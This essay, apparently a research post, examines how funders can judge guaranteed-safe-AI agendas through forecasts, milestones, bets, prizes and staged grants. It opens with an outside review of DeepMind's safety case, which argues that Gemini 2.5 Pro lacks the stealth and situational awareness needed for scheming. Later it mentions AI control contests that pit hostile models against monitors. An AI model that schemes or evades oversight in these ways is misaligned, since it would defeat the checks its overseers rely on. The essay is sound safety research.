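In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The company reasoned that a model would need both awareness of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans to do this, and that tests showed Gemini lacked at least one. Like a mathematical guarantee, the safety case depended on a stated property, a particular system and a set of assumptions.

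*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six outside reviewers, who each spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months. They praised it as unusually explicit, but they had to guess at much of what it covered. It did not define "severe harm", so they chose their own definition, which included any single incident that cost more than $1 billion. They could not tell whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

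The reviewers also wanted to know how long the argument would remain valid. It depended on the model lacking certain abilities, and AI companies are working to improve some of them. The reviewers therefore recommended that a safety case state what behaviour would show that it no longer holds.

The reviewers next looked for counterexamples to the assumption about stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital cost it more than $460 million in 45 minutes. In both cases, ordinary checks failed to stop a bad change, and no stealth was required. CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm.

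The reviewers found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini did poorly on DeepMind's stealth tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. DeepMind had listed some doubts and said that its argument would hold for the near future, but it did not estimate how much risk those doubts left or how confident it was overall. The reviewers recommended that developers give such an estimate, or at least name the weakest parts of their case.

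The review has limits. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, and they had little contact with DeepMind. They also held the document to the standard for a real deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one. But the review took about four months of one person's time, which is little compared with a project like the £18 million one that ARIA cancelled.

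Two of the reviewers later worried that a safety case might exist without anybody understanding it, since AI can now write documents that merely look coherent. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the decision-maker write down what they do not understand and whether it matters. This would suit guarantee agendas in which AI helps to write the specification. The proposal is still untested because nobody has taken its tests of understanding.

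### The objection that the numbers are false precision

Many safety engineers would object to putting probabilities on a guarantee agenda. Diemert and colleagues report that when Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce published examples of numerical methods for assurance cases, they mostly failed or found that the methods gave implausible results. The reviewers of DeepMind's case also chose not to give figures for the strength of the evidence. They thought any figures would be highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the real dispute was about what the tests measured.

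This objection is strongest for the assumptions behind a guarantee against rare disasters, because nobody will see enough failures to check the figure. It is much weaker for forecasts of whether the team will find its proof, because everyone will know the answer within a few years, and a funder with many grants can check whether its 30% forecasts come true about 30% of the time.

A vague phrase like "quite plausible" may mean 20% to one reader and 70% to another. A team can instead give round numbers or ranges, say which ones are guesses, and check whether doubling or halving a guess would change the decision. If it would, that guess is worth investigating.

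### The worry that honest teams lose funding

A team that admits to a 6% chance of success may lose funding to one that promises a result. Some evidence suggests that researchers respond to this kind of pressure. In interviews for *Practices and Attitudes of Swiss Stakeholders Regarding Investigator-Initiated Clinical Trial Funding Acquisition*, people involved in clinical trials said that many trial leaders deliberately underestimate their budgets to improve their chances of funding. These reports are second-hand and concern costs rather than chances of success, but the temptation is similar.

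One trial sponsor responded by no longer letting trial leaders calculate their own budgets. Funders of guarantee agendas could likewise make their own delivery forecasts, as Open Philanthropy does, or ask outsiders for them. They could also require every applicant to use the same format, and consider each team's past accuracy so that an inflated figure would count against the team next time.

Funders should not automatically reject proposals that state a low chance of success. If they insist on 80%, most applicants will claim 80%, whatever they believe. If success would be worth £1 billion, a 6% chance of it is worth £60 million on average, which could easily justify a £5 million grant.

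### What people hear in the word "guarantee"

Even a careful paper can mislead people who remember only the word "guarantee". Defenders of guaranteed safe AI say the word never meant zero risk. That is true of the 2024 paper, in which Dalrymple and colleagues count an upper limit on the probability of violating the specification as a guarantee. Supporters have also said that the approach does not suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify formally what is safe to say.

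But specialists can still take "guarantee" in its everyday sense. One critic, who had attended the workshop where the paper was drafted, liked the idea of monitoring a system while it runs, but said this would be pointless if people really believed they had a guarantee. Under the paper's definition, monitoring is still useful because it can reveal that an assumption has failed. If someone who attended the workshop could misread the word, a minister or a journalist certainly could.

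Many people read only a paper's title and summary, so defining "guaranteed" deep in the text will not prevent misunderstanding. The simplest remedy is to put the limit and the conditions next to the word every time, as in "a guaranteed limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, if these five assumptions hold".

### A model statement

For the invented water network, a statement of confidence might read:

> The team aims to prove that its AI controller will keep the pressure in the town's water network below 8 bar, with at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure per year. The guarantee covers normal use and the loss of any one pump, but not sabotage, earthquakes or pipes that the town changes after the survey. It assumes that the survey is accurate to within 5%, that no two pumps fail at once and that the sensors work. The trusted base also includes the specification, the proof checker and the controller's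 hardware. The team estimates a 15% chance of a proof by the end of 2028 and a 6% chance that the town will be using the controller by the end of 2029. It had guessed 10% for the second figure before multiplying the probabilities of the steps. If it finds a proof, it will be 99.9% sure that the theorem is correct and 90% sure that the assumptions will hold for a year. If the argument fails, it guesses a 5% chance of dangerous pressure. The total risk would then be about 1 in 200 a year, nearly all of it from the assumptions failing. The team will halve both delivery figures if it has no proof for a single pumping station by the end of 2027, and lower its confidence in the assumptions if the survey is wrong at more than 2 of 50 test sites. It will publish every change within a month, with the old figure, the new figure and the reason.

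## Milestones that tell a funder something

A milestone is a dated result, described in advance, whose success or failure should change confidence in an agenda. The invented water-network team set one when it promised to halve its delivery figures if it had no proof for a single pumping station by the end of 2027. Many milestones in grant proposals do not meet this definition, because a team can publish a paper, hold a workshop or release some software whether or not its main idea works.

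A milestone is informative only if an agenda whose approach can deliver the guarantees it promises would usually pass, and one whose approach can't would usually fail.

### How much a pass is worth

Suppose 10 of the 100 agendas a funder is considering are sound, but the funder cannot tell which. It sets a test that 80% of sound agendas and 20% of unsound ones would pass. Eight sound agendas pass, and so do 18 of the 90 unsound ones. An agenda that passes has an 8 in 26 chance of being sound, or 31%. Of the 74 that fail, two are sound, which is under 3%.

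Suppose 10 of 100 agendas are sound, and 8 of those pass a milestone. If 70% of the unsound agendas also pass, that adds 63 passes. A pass then raises the chance that an agenda is sound from 10% to only about 11%, so the funder learns almost nothing even when the team has done everything it promised.

Bayes' rule gives the same answers in one line:

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate if sound ÷ pass rate if unsound)

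The odds start at 1 to 9. The first test multiplies them by 4, and the easier one by only 8/7. Other pass rates give quite different results:

| Test | Sound agendas that pass | Unsound agendas that pass | Chance of being sound after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good test | 80% | 20% | 31% | 2.7% |
| Too easy | 80% | 70% | 11% | 6.9% |
| Basic check | 98% | 50% | 18% | 0.4% |
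| Very hard | 20% | 1% | 69% | 8.2% |

A funder learns little when a team passes a basic check but a lot when it fails, so the check is worth running early, before much money has been spent. Passing a very hard test is more informative than failing it, because most sound agendas fail it too.

Passing two good tests in a row raises the chance to 64%, but only if the second test checks something new. Proving a second toy system safe with the same method mostly repeats the first test.

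The pass rates are usually guesses. A funder can ask a supporter and a sceptic to write down their estimates before the test, and redesign the test if the sceptic expects most unsound agendas to pass. Sometimes the funder can measure part of a pass rate by planting flaws and checking whether they are caught, as the organisers of the neural network verification competition do with hidden counterexamples.

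### A bet on an unpickable lock

On 10 August 2024, Ben Goldhaber published a list of 14 projects that he and Omohundro had drawn up to advance Omohundro and Tegmark's plan for provably safe systems. One project was a mechanical lock that nobody could pick. Designers would simulate locks and ways of picking them, then prove that no mechanical method could open the chosen design.

A lock is small and cheap, but a proof about one has to account for real metal parts and a determined opponent. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic, who had declined to co-write the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI, called the project "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach". He offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to 10 to 1, that nobody would attempt it or the attempt would fail.

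Omohundro did not want to bet. In the discussion of the plan he had written with Tegmark, he explained that he was not predicting that the projects would happen, only that they should, and that he saw no huge barriers. A funder cannot score a "should". Goldhaber took the bet and staked $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000, on these terms:

| Deadline | What has happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
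| End of 2026 | There is no formally verified design, or the proof does not rule out mechanical picking, or there are fewer than three matching copies of the lock | Hatfield-Dodds wins |
| End of 2027 | Experts have made credible attempts to pick the lock, and all have failed | Goldhaber wins |
| End of 2027 | Somebody has picked the lock | Hatfield-Dodds wins |
| End of 2027 | It is unclear whether anyone really produced the locks, or nobody has made a credible attempt to pick one | Neutral, and each gives half of his stake to an agreed charity |

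The design also had to allow at least 1,000 different keys, and the people trying to pick the lock would see it in advance. Goldhaber questioned the need for three copies because he thought even one prototype would be an important experiment. Hatfield-Dodds replied that someone might bend a part of the only copy a few hours into a public challenge, and suggested a neutral result in that case, which Goldhaber accepted. They chose Raemon, from the team that runs the online forum LessWrong, as arbiter, and Raemon expected to follow the team's majority vote.

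If we ignore the neutral result, Goldhaber breaks even with a 1,000 in 11,000 chance of winning, or about 9%. But a neutral result would cost Hatfield-Dodds $5,000 and Goldhaber only $500, so the odds are a less exact guide to what the two men believed. If Hatfield-Dodds counted a donation as a loss, he would lose money on average whenever the chance of a neutral result was above one in six, even if Goldhaber had no chance of winning.

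By mid-April 2025, Goldhaber had written that his probability had "fallen below 10%". He had expected at least one relevant project combining hardware and software to start in the previous six months, and none had. He did not concede, because he was unsure how much AI alone might speed things up. He had not given a starting figure, so the size of the drop is unknown, and "below 10%" could be above or below the break-even point. Still, few supporters of a guarantee agenda have publicly lowered their probability on a test agreed with a critic and explained why.

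In early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a verified design, so Hatfield-Dodds was very likely to win when the first deadline passed at the end of the month.

### What the bet does and does not test

His win would say little about whether such a proof is possible, because nobody seems to have made a serious attempt. Suppose that without dedicated funding, even a sound approach would have had only a 15% chance of producing the lock in time, and an unsound one a 1% chance. From a starting point of 10%, success would have raised the chance that the approach is sound to 63%, but the lack of a lock lowers it only to 8.7%. (These pass rates are invented.)

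Hatfield-Dodds had offered to discuss making the bet conditional on somebody registering an attempt. That condition would have made the bet a better test of the method. The version they agreed on mainly tested whether anyone would start, which is useful evidence about delivery. A funder who wants to know about the method can pay for an attempt.

The bet also left open what counts as picking a lock. One reader asked about a custom-built device that opens the lock without damaging it, in a way no traditional locksmith would expect. Another imagined an electronic key with pressure sensors and adjustable cuts. The first reader wanted a rough definition in advance. Someone else replied that finding a good definition was much of the difficulty, so the arbiter should judge afterwards whether the proof had used an adequate one.

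A funder that wants to test only the proof should list the attackers' permitted tools in advance. If it also wants to test the specification, it should instead let attackers use methods the designers did not anticipate, and ask the arbiter whether a reasonable buyer would say the lock had been picked.

The same dispute arose over an unrelated lock in 2026. *The Unpickable Lock* (Vedhathiri, 2026) describes a design by the engineer Shane Wighton in which turning the key moves the internal mechanism out of the reach of tools. Omohundro had suggested a similar principle in 2024, separating the part that reads the key from the part that checks it. Within weeks, somebody had defeated Wighton's lock, according to Hackaday's *Defeating The [Works By Design]’s Unpickable Lock* (2026). One reader of that article argued that any lock reveals some information as it moves, so a lock can be unpickable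 only against a limited amount of effort, and another asked who sets the limit.

A smaller bet avoids some of these problems. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Max and Thomas bet $256 on whether a false proof would get past Lean's checks within a year. They disagreed only about how likely this was. They agreed beforehand that such a proof would reveal both a seriously misaligned AI model and an urgent need to make Lean more secure, so neither could later dismiss the result as irrelevant.

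### Plans without prototypes

Critics of Dalrymple's plan had asked for a toy example as early as 2023. Hatfield-Dodds made the same complaint about guaranteed safe AI in general, in a comment on Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. He called the approach "vaporware", software that people announce but never deliver, and wrote that he would love to see a demonstration and perhaps lose his bet, but that detailed papers and posts did not persuade him.

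The lack of demonstrations also affects what governments are told. *A layman friendly summary of alignment research*, adapted from a note for the French administration, describes "safe by design" approaches as still in development and of speculative value.

Goldhaber thought "vaporware" was unfair. The joint paper was less than a year old, and ARIA and others were funding projects that would serve as tests. No researcher he knew of had promised a major project in 2024. Several researchers wanted to clarify the concepts first and build later, when AI could do more of the work.

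There is a good economic argument for waiting. In 2024, Goldhaber and Omohundro imagined a software team that spends a year building an AI system to control an industrial process safely. They suggested that two years later, an AI tool might produce a verified version in an afternoon from a description of the requirements. A team that expects this should spend its time on the requirements.

But a prototype mainly tests whether anyone can write an adequate specification and world model, and that stays nearly as hard when proofs take less work. The two years have also passed, and AI now writes many kinds of proof quickly. In 2024, a sound agenda could easily have lacked a prototype because building one took too much labour. That explanation is weaker now, so a missing prototype is stronger evidence against an agenda than it was then.

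A verified prototype agent that plays a game would show that the mathematics works on a computer, but it would provide no evidence about modelling real things, because a game's designers write its rules.

Ammann's own post contains a better candidate. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation fitted to real data. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber on the bat, which the engineers represented with three extra springs. The robot became good enough to beat most human players, but Ammann notes that nobody had certified a limit on the simulation's error. A guarantee team could state such a limit and then play 10,000 shots to check whether the error ever exceeds it. The experiment would be cheap and safe, and it would soon show if the model was wrong.

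### Heilmeier's exams

George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA in the mid-1970s, wrote a list of questions that the agency still uses to judge proposals. They cover what the researchers are trying to do, explained without jargon, how it is done today, what is new in their approach and why it should succeed. They also cover who would care, what the risks are, and how much money and time the work needs. The last question is what "exams" halfway through and at the end will show whether the project has succeeded.

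Most guarantee agendas explain their motivation and goal well. Tegmark and Omohundro explained clearly why current methods might fail and what a world with provably safe machines would look like, but they set no tests of progress or success. ARIA's first thesis did better because it described a demonstration for each technical area and gave an end date for the programme.

Heilmeier's list lets applicants choose exams that they would pass anyway. A funder can address this by also asking how often a team with a bad idea would pass the exam.

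### Inviting people to break it

An open challenge tests a guarantee by offering outsiders a reward or recognition for defeating it. The result depends heavily on who tries. Around 1790, the London locksmith Joseph Bramah put a lock in his shop window and offered 200 guineas to anyone who could pick it. No one succeeded until 1851, when the American locksmith Alfred Hobbs opened it after some 51 hours of work spread over 16 days.

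If one team of attackers has a 30% chance of finding a fatal flaw, a flawed system survives 70% of the time, which makes the challenge as weak as the easy test in the table. With five such teams working independently, a flawed system survives only 17% of the time. But the teams may share habits and blind spots, which would make the real figure higher.

A single red team's failure to break a system, as in the HACMS exercise, is only limited evidence that the system is secure. Organisers can learn more by also giving the attackers a second system with a planted flaw. If the attackers miss that flaw, their failure to break the first system means little.

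Goldhaber would like to see much larger contests for AI control, a field that tests whether safeguards can contain an AI system that is trying to get around them. He imagined thousands of people building hostile models while thousands of others design ways to monitor them, as at a hackers' convention. He also recognised that this might not work because outsiders may have no access to the most advanced models, the organisers may fail to collect good data, and the contest may not resemble conditions inside an AI company.

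### Prizes

A funder who offers a prize pays only for success and does not need to guess which team has the best idea. In March 2004, DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. No vehicle went more than about seven miles. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a similar course of 132 miles, and a Stanford team won $2 million.

The first race, in 2004, was a very hard test, like the last row of the table, so a failure should have changed few minds. A funder who took it as proof that driverless cars were impossible would have made a serious mistake. The failure cost DARPA no prize money, and the race was easy to repeat.

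Prizes work best when success is easy to recognise and hard to fake. A prize for a verified lock that survives expert attack would meet both conditions, but a prize for the best specification of "harmless" would not, because the judges would need to know the answer already. Goldhaber and Omohundro suggested prizes for the parts of a guaranteed safe system, and asked whether the rules of such a prize could resist people looking for loopholes. Prizes also favour teams that already have money, because teams have to pay their own costs until they win.

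### Paying in stages

A staged grant releases money as the team passes tests. Suppose a project costs £5 million, success would be worth £30 million, and the approach has a 10% chance of being sound. If a sound approach always succeeds and an unsound one always fails, funding the whole project upfront loses £2 million on average.

Now suppose the funder pays £0.5 million for a first stage that ends with the good test from the table, and pays the remaining £4.5 million only if the team passes. The team has a 26% chance of passing. If it passes, it has a 31% chance of success, which is worth £9.2 million. On average, the funder comes out about £0.7 million ahead, so the test makes the grant worth funding when it otherwise would not be.

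If unsound agendas pass 70% of the time, staging does not help. Even after a pass, the chance of success is only 11%, which is worth £3.4 million, less than the £4.5 million still to pay. The funder should stop whatever the result, so it should not pay for the test. Before agreeing to any milestone, a funder can ask which results would change its decision, because a milestone is no use in deciding whether to continue if none would.

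Staging has a drawback, since the good test also rejects a fifth of the sound agendas. It also works only if the funder stops when an agenda fails. After two years of friendly meetings, a funder may be tempted to call a failure a delay, so it helps to write the stopping rule into the grant. The rule should also cover events outside the project, such as the faster AI progress that led ARIA to cancel its machine learning award before any test. A grant could, for example, end the work if a commercial model can do the same task for less than £10,000.

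### OpenAI's four years

In July 2023, OpenAI announced that it would try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. It promised the project a fifth of the computing power it had secured up to that date. The four-year target was probably the best-known deadline in AI safety, though the project was not a guarantee agenda because OpenAI did not promise proofs.

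OpenAI set a date for the goal but no clear test of whether it had been met. It said that success would include convincing machine learning and safety researchers that the problem was solved, but it did not specify which researchers, how many, or by what evidence. It also set no intermediate results for the first or second year. In May 2024, the project's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI broke up the team.

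The deadline is July 2027, but outsiders have learned little about the research from it. Yearly tests would have helped them judge whether the work was failing or the company had lost interest in it. Leike said when he left that his team had struggled to get computing power, which suggests the company had lost interest, but a missed test would have given outsiders a way to check.

### Easy targets

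When funding depends on a milestone, researchers have a reason to choose one they can reach. The largest gains in certified robustness came on small images, with only tiny changes to them allowed, where progress was easiest to show. Similarly, a team that promises a safe AI for the electricity grid might spend three years verifying a thermostat, which is a much easier problem.

Having a sceptic help choose the test reduces this problem. Hatfield-Dodds chose the lock from Goldhaber's list because he expected the attempt to fail, and Goldhaber accepted it because success would be important. A test that both sides consider fair is unlikely to be trivial. The sceptic could still insist on something impossible, so the team needs a veto.

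The funder can also keep part of the test hidden until the day it is run, and require the verified system to do its job about as well as an ordinary one. Without that performance requirement, a team could pass with a controller that is safe because it hardly does anything.

### What to ask of theory

Milestones can do more damage to theoretical work. Theorists can't schedule insights, and if they have to show a demonstration every six months, they will work on problems that produce demonstrations. Logical induction had no practical use, so a funder who judged it by products would have stopped funding it. Goldhaber's colleagues who want to settle concepts first can reasonably ask for the same patience.

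Theory still does not deserve unlimited trust. A funder can ask for things that a sound theory would usually provide and an empty one would not:

- **An open problem, stated so that outsiders would recognise a solution.** MIRI described the problem of logical uncertainty in 2014 and published an answer in 2016. ARC's conjecture about random circuits is precise enough for a stranger to refute.
- **A small example worked out in full.** Nobody has to build software for this, but the planned infra-Bayesian Super Mario lacked even a clear description.
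- **A result that would end the work.** This might be a proof that the goal is impossible, or a simple case that the theory cannot handle after three years.
- **Somebody outside the group who can use the theory.** If another researcher can extend it or find a mistake in it, the ideas do not depend on one person's intuition.

Reviews every two or three years suit this kind of work better than quarterly targets. The results also need to be open to at least a few independent experts, unlike those of MIRI's private 2017 project.

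Theorists can build a track record by making small forecasts about their own progress. Commenting on another project, Hatfield-Dodds said its claims would be much more credible if it published annual reports with numerical, usually accurate forecasts of cost and success. He added that the best time for a group without such a record to start one is now.

### Milestones for the water network

The team with the water-pressure controller might agree on the following with its funder:

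| Date | Pass condition | Funding decision |
|---|---|---|
| End of March 2027 | Engineers dig at 50 random sites and find the pipe survey wrong at no more than 2 | Pass: £0.5 million to model and verify one pumping station. Fail: pay for a new survey first |
| End of 2027 | A small program checks a proof that the controller keeps one real station below 8 bar, and the controller uses no more electricity than the present one | Pass: £1.5 million to extend the work to the whole network. Fail: stop, unless the team can name a fault that it can repair in six months |
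| End of June 2028 | For a week with one pump off, all readings from 30 sensors hidden from the team fall inside the model's predicted ranges, none wider than 1 bar | Pass: continue with the proof. Fail: move the remaining money from proof to modelling |
| End of 2028 | The program checks a proof for the whole network. Five outside teams, who may choose any pattern of water use and switch off any one pump, fail to push a test rig above 8 bar, and at least four of them find a flaw planted in a second controller | Pass: £2 million to install the controller. Fail: publish the results and stop |
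| End of 2029 | The town has used the controller for three months, and staff have had to take over no more than twice | Pass: invite a second town to apply. Fail: pay only for a study of what went wrong |

The third milestone's 1 bar limit stops the team from passing with a vague model, since a prediction of "between 0 and 20 bar" would always be right. A sceptical engineer should choose where to put the 30 sensors.
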